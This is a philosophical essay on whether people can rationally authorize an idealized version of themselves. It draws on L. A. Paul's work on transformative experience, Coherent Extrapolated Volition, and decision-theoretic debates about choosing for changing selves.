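# Transformative experience and whether people can authorize an idealized version of themselves

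## What are people being asked to authorize?

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term for an experience that teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and also changes what she cares about most. Her standard examples include having a first child and going to war. The idea also bears on proposals for a powerful AI to act on what people would want if they knew far more and had reflected far longer, even where that differs from what they ask for now. Someone who agreed to this would be authorizing an idealized self, the version of her with that added knowledge and reflection, to decide matters that are now hers to decide. Philosophers have discussed idealized selves since the nineteenth century, mostly to say what is good for a person. Whether a person can authorize one is a different question, and Paul's work gives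 a reason to doubt that she can.

### Transformative experience

Paul likes to introduce her idea with a fantasy. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, she offers the reader a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and the change is permanent. Vampires gain strength, speed, immortality and intense new senses, but they have to avoid sunlight, sleep in coffins and drink blood, though only from humanely farmed animals. The reader's friends, who used to share the reader's interests and views, have all become vampires and are delighted. They say they would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human.

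Their enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, because she doesn't know what being a vampire is like and no description from her friends will tell her. The bite will also change the preferences she would use to judge the result, and her friends are already judging by vampire standards. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this without having the experience. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, her values or her sense of who she is. Only an experience that does both is transformative in Paul's strict sense.

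Many experiences teach people something new without changing what they value. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, uses Paul's example of the durian, a fruit whose smell people compare to dead rats. The comparison doesn't tell a newcomer what the fruit tastes like or whether she will enjoy it, but people don't reorganize their lives after trying one. War can change people more deeply. Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, follows a Marine, Karl Marlantes, from basic training to Vietnam and home again. A recruit like him can know beforehand that battle will be terrible, but not how it will be terrible, so he can't judge what it will do to him. On Paul's account, the new knowledge "scales up" into new values. She calls Marlantes a new self because the framework by which he made sense of his life had changed, though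 strictly speaking he was still the same person.

The claim about knowledge comes from an older thought experiment, which Frank Jackson presented in papers of 1982 and 1986. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* treats these papers as the classic statements of the argument. Jackson imagined a scientist named Mary, who lives at a time when people have discovered every physical fact. She has learned them all, including those about light, eyes and brains, from inside a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that a complete physical account of the world leaves something out.

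Paul doesn't need that conclusion. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, leaves open whether Mary gains a new fact, a new way of knowing an old one, or only an ability. What matters to her is that Mary could not have had it in the room. If Mary doesn't know what red looks like, she doesn't know whether the sight will delight or frighten her, and she doesn't know what delight at seeing red would feel like either. So she can't say what leaving the room is worth to her, insofar as its worth depends on how it will be for her. (Paul's wider case against choosing such experiences by expected value starts from this gap.)

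To get this result, Paul has to make Mary a little more ignorant than Jackson did. Jackson's Mary knows all of brain science, so she might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing the color will cause in her. Paul's Mary can't, and neither can an ordinary person deciding whether to have a child. This difference matters more for proposals to give Mary a machine with a very good model of human brains than it does in a paper about parenthood.

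Critics have challenged the parenthood case in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports their reply that people can learn something about what parenthood is like by helping to raise a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. It concedes that this kind of learning helps much less with gaining or losing a sense. How much people can know about an idealized self before authorizing it will depend largely on which of these two cases it resembles.

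### From desires to advisors

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in an essay for the forum LessWrong, use a simple example to show why few philosophers equate a person's good with whatever she happens to desire. A woman reaches for a glass because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. The obvious fix is to idealize her by asking what she would desire if she were fully informed. She would then not want to drink the bleach, but the method fails in other ordinary cases. It is good for a filmgoer to look up a film's start time, but her fully informed counterpart already knows it and has no desire to look it up. The two need different things, so the counterpart's desires don't show what is good for the filmgoer.

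Several philosophers therefore turned from what the informed self would want for herself to what she would advise. Peter Railton's 1986 formula, which Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of mistakes in reasoning or in fitting means to ends. This handles the cinema case, because the informed filmgoer would want her uninformed self to want to check the times. Muehlhauser and Williamson, following Connie Rosati, call such views ideal advisor theories. On these theories, what is good for a person is what her idealized self would want her actual self to want.

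The word "vividly" implies that a complete list of facts is not enough. In 1971, John Rawls had more explicitly required the person to review "what it would be like" to carry out the plans she was choosing among. Mary lacks this kind of knowledge in her room. In the 1990s, two decades before Paul's book, David Sobel and Rosati based objections to ideal advisors on the difficulty of supplying it.

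The bleach case is persuasive because the correction doesn't change the woman's aims. She wanted water before anyone told her about the bleach, and she still wants it afterwards. She would thank whoever stopped her, for reasons she already had. An idealizing change that also altered her aims would need a different defense.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal to build a machine around idealized wishes is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which goes far beyond the bleach example. It suggests that a powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want after certain changes, then act where those wants agree. Yudkowsky summarized the idea, usually shortened to CEV, in a sentence he called poetic, then explained it phrase by phrase, mostly with stories about a man named Fred.

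"Knew more" covers cases like the bleach case. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. "Thought faster" covers the solution Fred would have found with another week of thinking, and Yudkowsky extends it to thinking smarter, with more neurons if necessary. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers changes in character. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but he hates Steve, and he also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the murder from what Fred, properly understood, wants. "Had grown up farther together" requires the machine to extrapolate how people would develop together, because nobody's values mature in isolation.

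The rest of the sentence governs what the machine does with the results. It acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and leaves options open where human development can't be predicted. It also acts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong and settled preference in a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in most of the rest, so the machine doesn't just count how many people hold each wish. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that people's own views determine which of their desires count, so if Fred would not want his hatred to count, it doesn't. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the process to rewrite or replace itself.

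Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an initial dynamic, a process to start from, rather than a constitution for the future. Its purpose was "to ask what solution we want." He worried that programmers who wrote down a handful of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about and make their own mistakes permanent. He pointed to how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and supposed that people today have equally large blind spots. He wanted a process that could find such errors, including his own, without giving the programmers more say than anyone else. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed acting on extrapolated wishes, the system was meant to shut down or become something they did want.

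That hatch depends on the objections of the extrapolated people, though, which are not the same as the objections of the people alive when the machine starts. Yudkowsky's scheme gives present decisions some weight, but a future self's predictable horror can outweigh them. He called the gap between present and extrapolated selves "distance". An extrapolated wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it to her, at medium distance if she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance if her present self finds it "blankly incomprehensible". He suggested that a machine should be much slower to act on a distant self's "do this" than on its "don't", but in the same paper he had second thoughts about building such rules into the starting process.

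CEV also differs in purpose from the theories it resembles. Railton was defining a person's good, and a definition has to be right in every case. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that CEV is a way of finding out what people value, which could be useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate. This protects it from some philosophical counterexamples, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be bound by the findings.

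### Three different things to agree to

From here on, "authorization" means an act by which a person, as she is now, gives a change, or the verdict of her changed self, standing to decide for her. "Authorizing an idealized self" can refer to at least three such acts, which are easy to confuse.

A person might authorize a change to herself and then live as the result. Becoming a vampire is one example, and gentler ones are decades of study, a treatment that makes her kinder, or an enhancement of her intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and would need years of intensive education before he could say how to program a safe AI. He asks whether today's Fred would recognize the man he would be after that education.

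She might instead authorize a machine to predict what the vampire she would have become would want for her, and to arrange her affairs accordingly while she remains human. CEV works this way. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would "predict what an idealized version of us would want". In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky sketched the simplest version. The machine models how a person decides, separates her basic values from her beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own better ones and runs the model again. In the bleach example, the machine would give her water. The person need not undergo anything new, which may remove part of Paul's problem, but she has to live under decisions whose reasons she may be unable to follow. Yudkowsky would not allow this between friends. He thought that if Fred has heard the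 argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because human beings are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of meddling. He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence.

A person might instead authorize a procedure whose result nobody yet knows. When CEV's designers started it, they would have only a rule for producing verdicts, and those verdicts might change the rule. People accept similar procedures when they agree to abide by an election, but they usually know who the candidates are. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome first and return a single yes or no, but he was torn about it. A judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was to trust nothing until one has seen it work better than oneself. That would be a reason to accept the procedure on its record, without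 first understanding where it leads.

CEV combines the last two of these acts, and it could lead to the first if the extrapolated wishes favored changing people. A successful objection to being changed may therefore not apply to being governed by a prediction, or may need a different premise to apply.

### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the case against authorization takes three premises.

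1. Idealizing changes of the size that such proposals describe are transformative.
2. A person cannot assess a transformative change by her own lights.
3. To authorize a change, or the verdicts of the self it would produce, a person must be able to assess that change by her own lights.

Therefore, present people cannot authorize these changes, or the verdicts of the selves they would produce.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines several ideas from people with different purposes. None of the works discussed so far contains all of it.

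The ideas behind the first two premises predate Paul's book. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Villiger (2024) finds Sidgwick, Sobel and Rosati all referring to experiences that change what a person knows and values. He credits Paul with combining the two kinds of change in one concept and arguing that this creates a distinctive puzzle about choice. In 2013, a year before the book appeared, Muehlhauser and Williamson applied Sobel's objections to CEV. One claim they took from him, that some lives can only be evaluated by living them, is close to premise 2. They thought that at least one design could escape most of his objections. But they were asking whether an extrapolated self would give good advice, and did not ask whether the present person had the standing to put that self in charge.

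Later writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend or value, do cite Paul, usually briefly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites her when observing that people can deliberately change their values by adopting a new way of life. It adds that satisfying better-informed preferences is only a partial solution, because it leaves open how to help someone whose informed preferences themselves change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that, because transformative experiences are mostly inaccessible to an AI assistant, an assistant that holds its users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson in the three premises of the argument against CEV, which uses Paul's work to warn against changing people.

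Premise 3 has the least support in this literature. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) comes closest to it, asking which of people's preferences "should have authority and legitimacy" when an AI can influence what they want. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change and suggests that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal for them. This falls short of saying that authority requires foresight. Paul writes about rational choice, and a person can presumably give valid permission for something she has chosen unwisely.

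Premise 2 is also stronger than what Paul defends. In the vampire essay, she claims only that a person can't rationally choose to become a vampire *if* she wants to base the choice on what it would be like. Under the same condition she can't rationally refuse, because she doesn't know what she would be missing. So a person who turns down an idealized self because she pictures its life as cold or joyless is relying on the same sort of guess as one who accepts because she pictures it as wise and serene.

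## Can a person know in advance what such a change is worth to her?

The case against authorizing an idealized self depends on the premise that a person cannot assess a transformative change by her own standards. Paul's best-known argument for something like this premise concerns the ordinary way of making a big decision, in which a person asks how good each possible future would be for her and how likely it is. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child can't rationally judge how good having one would be for her.

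### The missing value

Decision theorists formalize this way of choosing as the maximization of expected value. A person lists the possible outcomes of each act open to her, gives every outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. For an act A,

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o),

where o ranges over the outcomes, P(o | A) is the probability of an outcome if she does A, and V(o) is its value to her. A rational chooser takes the act with the highest total. Paul doesn't expect real people to do this precisely, and she allows for rough values, uncertainty and some mistaken beliefs.

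Guides for prospective parents often urge them to picture themselves in five or ten years and ask whether they would be happy. For anyone who decides this way, V(o) is a subjective value, which she assigns to an outcome based on what living it would be like for her. Paul argues that a woman can't know what having her own child is like until she has one, just as Mary can't know what red looks like until she leaves her room. So she can't fill in V(o), even approximately, and can't complete the calculation. Paul compares her to someone deciding what a lottery ticket is worth without knowing the prize. She might write down a number that later turns out to be right, but Paul would put this down to luck, since she had no rational basis for the number when she wrote it.

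Decision theorists also have rules for people who don't know the probabilities. The maximin rule selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax selects the act whose best outcome is best. Paul thinks that neither helps, because both still compare the values of outcomes. Her example is a visitor to Australia choosing between toast with marmalade and toast with Vegemite. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to her that the visitor could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. Paul replied that the visitor still wouldn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be. That is a good reply for expected value, which depends on how large the values are. But maximin needs only a ranking, and the visitor can rank disgusting Vegemite below marmalade without having tasted it. A cautious person can therefore apply maximin despite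 the ignorance Paul describes, but if she does, she will usually stay as she is.

Paul's conclusion about parenthood has the same condition as her conclusion about vampires. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), her reply to critics, she says the decision can't be rational if the person bases it on what she thinks parenthood would be like for her. This doesn't apply to someone who chooses to have a child because she wants an heir or more help on the farm. Paul also says that people who do care about the experience can choose rationally if they choose in order to discover what it is like.

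The conclusion also depends on what decision theory is for. Villiger points out that Paul treats values and degrees of belief as real mental states and expects rationality to govern how a person deliberates as well as what she chooses. Many economists instead infer preferences from behavior and count any suitably consistent pattern of choices as rational. Other theorists judge only the option chosen, whatever the reason for choosing it. If trying for a child had the highest expected utility, they would approve of a woman who tried for one because it rained on her birthday. Paul's problem mainly affects people who want to reason their way to a decision, which presumably includes anyone wondering whether to let an idealized self decide for her.

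### Borrowed numbers

Suppose such a woman finds a survey in which 70 percent of parents rate the value of their lives as parents at 10 and 30 percent rate it at −5. She rates the value of staying childless at 3. (These numbers are invented.) She can then draw up a table.

| | She is like the 70 percent | She is like the 30 percent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 10 | −5 | 5.5 |
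| Stay childless | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The top row comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so she should have a child. She has turned her ignorance about value into ordinary uncertainty about which kind of person she is. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) explains that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a more general form of this procedure. He treats the values a person might come to assign to an outcome as further things she is uncertain about, and gives each a probability based on testimony and statistics.

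The woman's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that her figures are comparable. Parents supplied the 10 and the −5, while the 3 is her own, so she has to assume that a stranger's 10 means what a 10 would mean coming from her. The standard way to give such numbers a meaning, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to have a person compare sure things with gambles. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst −5, then valuing childlessness at 3 means being indifferent between staying childless and a gamble with about a 53 percent chance of the best outcome and a 47 percent chance of the worst. But to identify that gamble, she has to compare her present life with two lives she has never led, and Paul argued that she can't do this.

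The result depends on how satisfied parents' scale compares with hers and on her chance of being like them. If the life they call a 10 would be only a 6 on her scale, having a child is worth 0.7 × 6 − 1.5 = 2.7, and she should stay childless. With the original values, having a child is the better choice only if her chance of being like the satisfied parents is above about 53 percent.

Randell objects to measuring values this way for a different reason. The method assumes that a chance of an outcome matters only because of the outcome itself, but for a mountaineer the danger is part of what makes the climb worthwhile. She argues that some transformative choices are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and part of her later pride may come from having faced that risk and still helped her students. If so, her preferences among gambles won't accurately reveal what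 the outcomes are worth to her.

Real surveys are also less clear-cut than the invented one. Paul cites an analysis in which no group of parents, including those whose children had left home, reported greater emotional well-being than people without children. Another study found greater life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. In 2015, Paul called the evidence mixed and controversial. She defines "Lucky Parents" as people whose lives are better than they would have been without children. Even a very large survey of this sort wouldn't show how many parents were lucky, because it compares parents with other people, who may have differed from them all along.

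### Learning a value secondhand

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, think that the woman can have good grounds for estimating the value of parenthood to her, even though she can't fully know in advance what it is like. Their reason is that two people can have the same experience and value it differently. Mary may love the taste of sugar while her guard prefers salt. If what an experience is like and what it is worth to someone are different things, a person might learn about its worth without knowing what it is like.

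Their main example is a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, which some retellings turn into a mystery box. Customers go in and have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary can't imagine what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that it would be good for her, so it would be rational to go in. The method works for bad experiences too. People who have never been tortured know enough to turn down a couple of dollars to undergo it.

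Dougherty and colleagues add that people can learn about the value of an experience by watching others have it. Anyone can see that a dog chasing a seagull along a beach is having a good time, even though nobody knows what it is like to be that dog. People can also reason from experiences they have had. If Mary has hated every intensely salty food she has tried and reads that Vegemite is intensely salty, she has a good reason to order the marmalade instead.

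Paul has conceded a good deal of this. Dougherty and colleagues report that she told them a customer could rationally trust the testimony about the closet. She thinks the problem arises with experiences that different people value very differently. She makes a similar concession in her original paper. Early on, she suggests that if a woman's perfect duplicate had a child first, the duplicate probably couldn't tell her enough for her to know what it was like. Later, she says that a duplicate could tell the woman what values to assign, and the calculation could then go ahead. She dismisses the case as science fiction, which is fair in a paper about parenthood, though the case is less remote if a machine can build a detailed model of a person. But in describing it, she separates knowing what an experience is like from knowing what it is worth, as her critics do.

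They also worry that the original argument rules out too much. Suppose someone asks Mary on a first date. If she thinks there is even a small chance it will eventually lead to children, her calculation has to include a value for parenthood. By Paul's reasoning, she can't assign that value, so she has no rational way to decide about the date. Most decisions carry some chance of a new kind of experience, so the same problem would affect nearly all of them. In her book, Paul concentrates on high-stakes choices.

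For those choices, Dougherty and colleagues agree that the calculation may be very hard, but they blame more familiar problems. One is not knowing *which* of many experiences a person will have, as opposed to what a particular experience is like. A new mother may feel delight or become depressed, and she could be unsure which it will be even if she had felt both before. Another is thin or confusing evidence. In an example they borrow from Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Everyone knows what toothpaste is like, but it is unclear how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste.

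This diagnosis changes what would help the woman, though it doesn't improve her evidence. If Paul's original argument is right, she can learn the missing value only by having the child, but if Dougherty and colleagues are right, better evidence about people like her would be enough.

### Similar lives and stretched imaginations

Some critics think a person already has more evidence than Paul allows. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome will be like are enough for a rational decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with the money worries and lost sleep that a person can expect from parenthood before having children. Many childless people already know what it is like to be poor and tired, and they can use that experience to form their expectations.

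Harman makes a related point about people who have helped to raise a much younger sibling. Paul answers that such a person may already have learned what parenthood is like, in which case her first child won't be a transformative experience for her. But if an experience stops counting as transformative whenever a person can assess it beforehand, then it is true by definition that nobody can assess a transformative experience beforehand. Anyone who uses the argument against idealized selves would have to show that an idealizing change is transformative for the particular person considering it, not just that the change is large.

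Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), in *Models of Transformative Decision-Making*, offer a mathematical model of how a rational person could choose among things she has never tried. In this hierarchical model, her experience of particular items informs her expectations about whole kinds of item, which in turn inform her expectations about a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an unfamiliar yellow grape. Suppose, with invented ratings out of ten, that she gives green grapes 7 and red grapes 8, and that varieties of the same fruit have rarely differed much for her. She can expect to rate the yellow grape about 7.5. For a fruit unlike any she has eaten, she has to rely on her experience of fruit in general, where her ratings might average 6 but range from 1 to 9. Her guess is much less precise, but she still has some basis for it. This fits Zimmerman and Ullman's claim that decisions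 about new experiences can be rational and still differ in difficulty.

One model of decisions that would change the chooser represents her as choosing between different selves, and is refined using empirical evidence. It measures the distance between selves separately from how happy the future self would be, so a person could count a future self's strangeness against it even if she expected that self to be happy. This describes the choice at issue better than the grape example does, but it describes how someone might choose and doesn't establish that she would be right about the self she picks.

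Other critics think a person could, in principle, imagine what a new experience is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amy Kind holds that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening of babysitting, so a person with a good enough imagination could scale up from babysitting to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly agrees that people could in principle work out what a new experience is like, but she thinks important details don't occur to them. For example, few people who picture a giraffe drinking coffee realize that the coffee will be cold before it reaches the stomach. People also trust what they imagine too much, as when a depressed person's family doesn't believe what they hear about the depression. If Arpaly is right, a person could in principle imagine her idealized self, but she should be suspicious of a vivid picture of it.

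Villiger reports a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that feelings about transformative outcomes are especially hard to predict, though people might be equally bad at predicting both.

### Which parents is she like?

The woman with the survey assumed that she had the same 70 percent chance as everyone else of being a satisfied parent. Sarah Moss gives a reason to doubt that she can know this. Suppose that half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. The 50 percent figure doesn't apply to a pregnant woman who is going to decline one. If she hasn't ruled out declining one, Moss argues, she doesn't know that the figure applies to her. People who undergo a transformative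 experience may differ in ways that matter just as much and are harder to spot.

Suppose that in the invented survey, only 40 percent of a small group of parents with a certain temperament were satisfied. For a member of that group, having a child is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, well below the 3 for staying childless. Moss's claim is about knowledge, however, and the woman needs only some degree of confidence to do the calculation. If she thinks she is as likely to belong to the group as not, her chance of being satisfied is about 55 percent and having a child is worth about 3.25. That is still slightly more than staying childless, but the decision now depends on a guess about her temperament that she can't check against the survey.

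### A choice of her own

Paul would object to the woman's method even if all her estimates were sound. Paul accepts that statistics can make a transformative choice rational, as Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), but she claims that the choice can't then also be authentic. To choose authentically, in Paul's sense, a person has to work out the value of each outcome for herself by imagining it from the inside. Villiger points out that even a person who miraculously knew the right value without having imagined the outcome would not be choosing authentically.

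Paul gives the example of Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy, but who decides against it purely because statistics indicate that she will be better off childless. Paul also imagines that the statistics are reversed, and that a woman called Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother, has a child because of them. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues find nothing bizarre about Anne's decision, since she has simply learned from other parents that she was probably wrong about what would make her happy. They think Paul conflates two senses in which deliberation can be first-personal. A person may imagine the outcomes from her own point of view, or she may aim to satisfy her own preferences. Being true to herself plausibly requires her to aim to satisfy her own preferences, but she can use evidence from other people to do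 so.

In later work, Paul gives a better reason to care about imagining. People want their choices to reflect an understanding of who they will become, and for this they need to grasp their future preferences as their own, which they can't do from a survey. Paul attributes this ideal to many people in modern Western cultures, but it is not clear how many of them act on it. Arvan mentions a study by Reuter and Messerli in which subjective value played only a minor role in people's decisions, and an argument by John Campbell that people usually base big decisions on their values, without first trying to grasp what each outcome would be like.

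The dispute shows that the argument against authorizing an idealized self is ambiguous. The argument says that a person can't assess a transformative change "by her own lights". If this means she can't imagine the change from the inside, Paul has given good reasons to believe it. But then it is hard to see why authorization should require that she be able to, since people regularly let doctors and lawyers decide things for them without being able to imagine having their expertise. If assessing the change means judging it by her own standards on the evidence she can get, the requirement is more reasonable, but testimony could in principle allow her to meet it.

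### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, the discovery of what it is like and who she will become. She needs neither testimony nor a forecast to choose on this basis. *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia can't tell what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows whether she values discovering these things. If she does, she has a reason to go that doesn't depend on the experience being good.

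This does not help someone choosing between two transformations. Arvan's encyclopedia entry gives the example of choosing between college, the army and a job abroad, which might all be transformative. Julia could discover who she would become by taking any of them. A person choosing between an idealizing procedure that gave her far more knowledge and one that made her much kinder would be in the same position. A machine that only predicted her idealized self would offer even less, because she would not change and so would never find out what being that self was like.

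Villiger notes a problem with the value of revelation. If it comes from how the discovery feels, a person can't know it in advance, just as she can't know the value of the rest of the experience. If it doesn't, it is the kind of value that Paul thinks an unknown experience might outweigh. Paul would then need to explain why the horror of a bad outcome couldn't outweigh the value of discovering what that outcome is like.

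Revelation, as a reason for choosing, also ignores the effects on other people. Julia's decision affects her patients and her family, and a decision to have a child affects the child. *Choosing to be changed* argues that the people a choice directly affects should often be able to accept the reasons for it, and curiosity about one's future self is rarely such a reason. Paul doesn't claim that revelation is the only legitimate reason for a transformative choice, so this is an objection to the weight she gives it. The objection is much more serious when the choice is to put an AI in charge of other people's affairs as well as one's own.

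The paper suggests that Julia should instead start from the values she already has. She values being a doctor and helping people in need, so she has reason to go, whatever the experience will be like. (Agnes Callard, another critic of revelation, has an alternative based on the gradual learning of values.) Starting from existing values looks promising for modest idealizing changes. Yudkowsky's Fred hates Steve but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, so he has a reason to want to be less hateful even if he doesn't know what a calmer life would feel like. It is less clear how far this reason extends, because a large enough change might also remove the values that supported it.

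### Nobody to ask

The most successful replies to Paul rely on people who have already been through the change. Millions of parents can say how their lives have gone, and researchers can compare parents of different temperaments. The Mystery Closet had thousands of satisfied customers. Nobody has yet become the kind of idealized self Yudkowsky described, who knows far more, thinks faster and is closer to the person she wished to be, so someone considering that change has no basis for figures like the 70 percent, the 10 or the −5.

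Other evidence is weaker. A person can watch a dog on a beach, but there is no idealized self for her to watch. If she was glad of similar experiences, such as a long education or growing out of a prejudice, she has some reason to expect to be glad of more. In the terms of the fruit example, though, she would be reasoning from grapes to a fruit unlike any she has eaten. Describing the changes as becoming "wiser" or "kinder" doesn't help much. Like "delicious" in Paul's exchange with Harman, these words suggest that the outcome would be good, but not how good it would be for her or what she would have to give up for it.

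Volunteers could begin to fill this gap in the evidence by going through smaller versions of the change and reporting back. But the first volunteers would probably be unusual, perhaps more curious than most people or more unhappy with who they are. A more cautious person would have to judge whether their reports applied to her, and for some time there would be no reports from people like her.

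## If preferences change, which self's preferences should judge the change?

Suppose a person knows how her life would go if she became an idealized version of herself, and how that idealized self would rate it. She might still be unable to decide whether to change, because the two selves want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of this kind that Derek Parfit published in 1984. A young Russian, a committed socialist, stands to inherit a fortune from his aristocratic relatives, and he realizes that the money may make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

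The young man can guess well enough what he will want as a rich landowner, so his problem isn't ignorance of what wealth is like. He doesn't want that landowner to speak for him. If he does lose his ideals, the older man will presumably say that he has grown up. His wife then has to decide which of them to listen to, and the older man's greater experience doesn't settle the matter. An idealized self would have a much larger advantage of the same kind over a present person.

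*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book manuscript on such decisions, describes a milder case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He likes the idea, but he can't reverse the decision, and he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If present preferences always took priority, Fernando could bind his older self however strongly that self objected. But the Russian would have no reason to protect his ideals if priority always went to later preferences.

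### Becoming someone else

In 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit made a more general claim than the Russian's. Big decisions, in her sense, affect the core of what a person believes and wants, can't be undone, and make them a "different person". If that phrase is taken literally, nobody survives a big decision. A woman's self-interest would then give her no more reason to care about her idealized self's happiness than about a stranger's.

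It is hard to believe that the landowner would literally be a different person from the young socialist. He would have the same birthday, debts and wife. Philosophers would call the two numerically identical, meaning they are one and the same individual. Rebecca Chan argues that a person can stay the same in this sense while their practical identity changes. Practical identity consists of a person's core preferences, goals and way of getting about in the world, and Chan thinks it is what matters for self-interest. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a nonbeliever should try to believe in God because the reward could be infinite. If faith would give the nonbeliever a new practical identity, then in the sense that matters for self-interest, someone else would collect the reward, so the appeal to his self-interest fails.

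The same objection would apply to recommending an idealizing change because the idealized self would be fulfilled. But it removes only the selfish reasons for the change. The Russian could be glad that a just man had a fortune without regarding that man as himself, and a woman who cares about her children could want a wiser person to look after them, whoever that person was. Chan's distinction also seems to allow for degrees. Someone who loses interest in football has changed her preferences without becoming someone else, and it isn't clear how much more she would have to lose before she did.

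According to the encyclopedia, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) and Molouki and colleagues (2020) found that people treat moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. People also regard bad or unwanted changes as more drastic than good ones, apparently because they expect to improve as they get older. An idealizing change would affect moral character more than most changes do, but people would also hear it described as an improvement. So they may accept a very large change as a continuation of themselves because they approve of its direction. But they would be judging that direction by their present values, and a self with other values might call the same change a decline.

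### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew thinks that a person should let all her selves have a say. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, compares someone facing a big decision to a state that has to choose on behalf of citizens who disagree. Each of her selves, past, present and future, puts its own values on the ways her whole life might go. To decide, she should use a weighted sum of them:

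V(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o).

Here uᵢ(o) is the value that self i assigns to outcome o, and the weights add up to 1. Only the selves that exist in an outcome contribute to its total. She then chooses the act with the highest expected V, given her present beliefs about what will happen.

Take an invented case. A woman is deciding whether to undergo an idealizing change. She gives staying as she is a score of 8, and if she stays, her later self will agree. She gives changing a 3, but the changed self would give it a 9. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

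- staying: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8
- changing: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Changing is better only if 9 − 6w is greater than 8, so w must be below 1/6. If she gives her two selves equal weight, changing scores 6, which is less than 8, so she should stay as she is. For changing to be better, she would have to give her changed self more than five times as much weight as her current self.

Pettigrew defends adding up the scores in this way with an argument about compromise. If two selves rate an outcome at 3 and 9, an overall rating of 10 is further from both ratings than 9 would be. He shows that when several outcomes are rated at once and distance is measured in a standard way, weighted averages are the only compromises that avoid this fault. The argument doesn't determine how much weight each self should get.

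The present self sets the weights, but Pettigrew thinks she must give every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond that she has a good deal of freedom. She may discount a future self because she finds its values alien, or treat all her selves as equally as she can. She may favor different weights after the change, but Pettigrew doesn't think this matters. A person who chooses for a group has to consider what the others want, but not how they would have weighed everyone's wishes in her place.

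This lets a person's present self take account of her idealized self's preferences without handing over the decision. She weighs the two sets of preferences herself, and her present ones don't have to win. It also means that two people with the same forecasts and preferences could reasonably decide differently, because one feels closer to her idealized self than the other does.

### Whose points?

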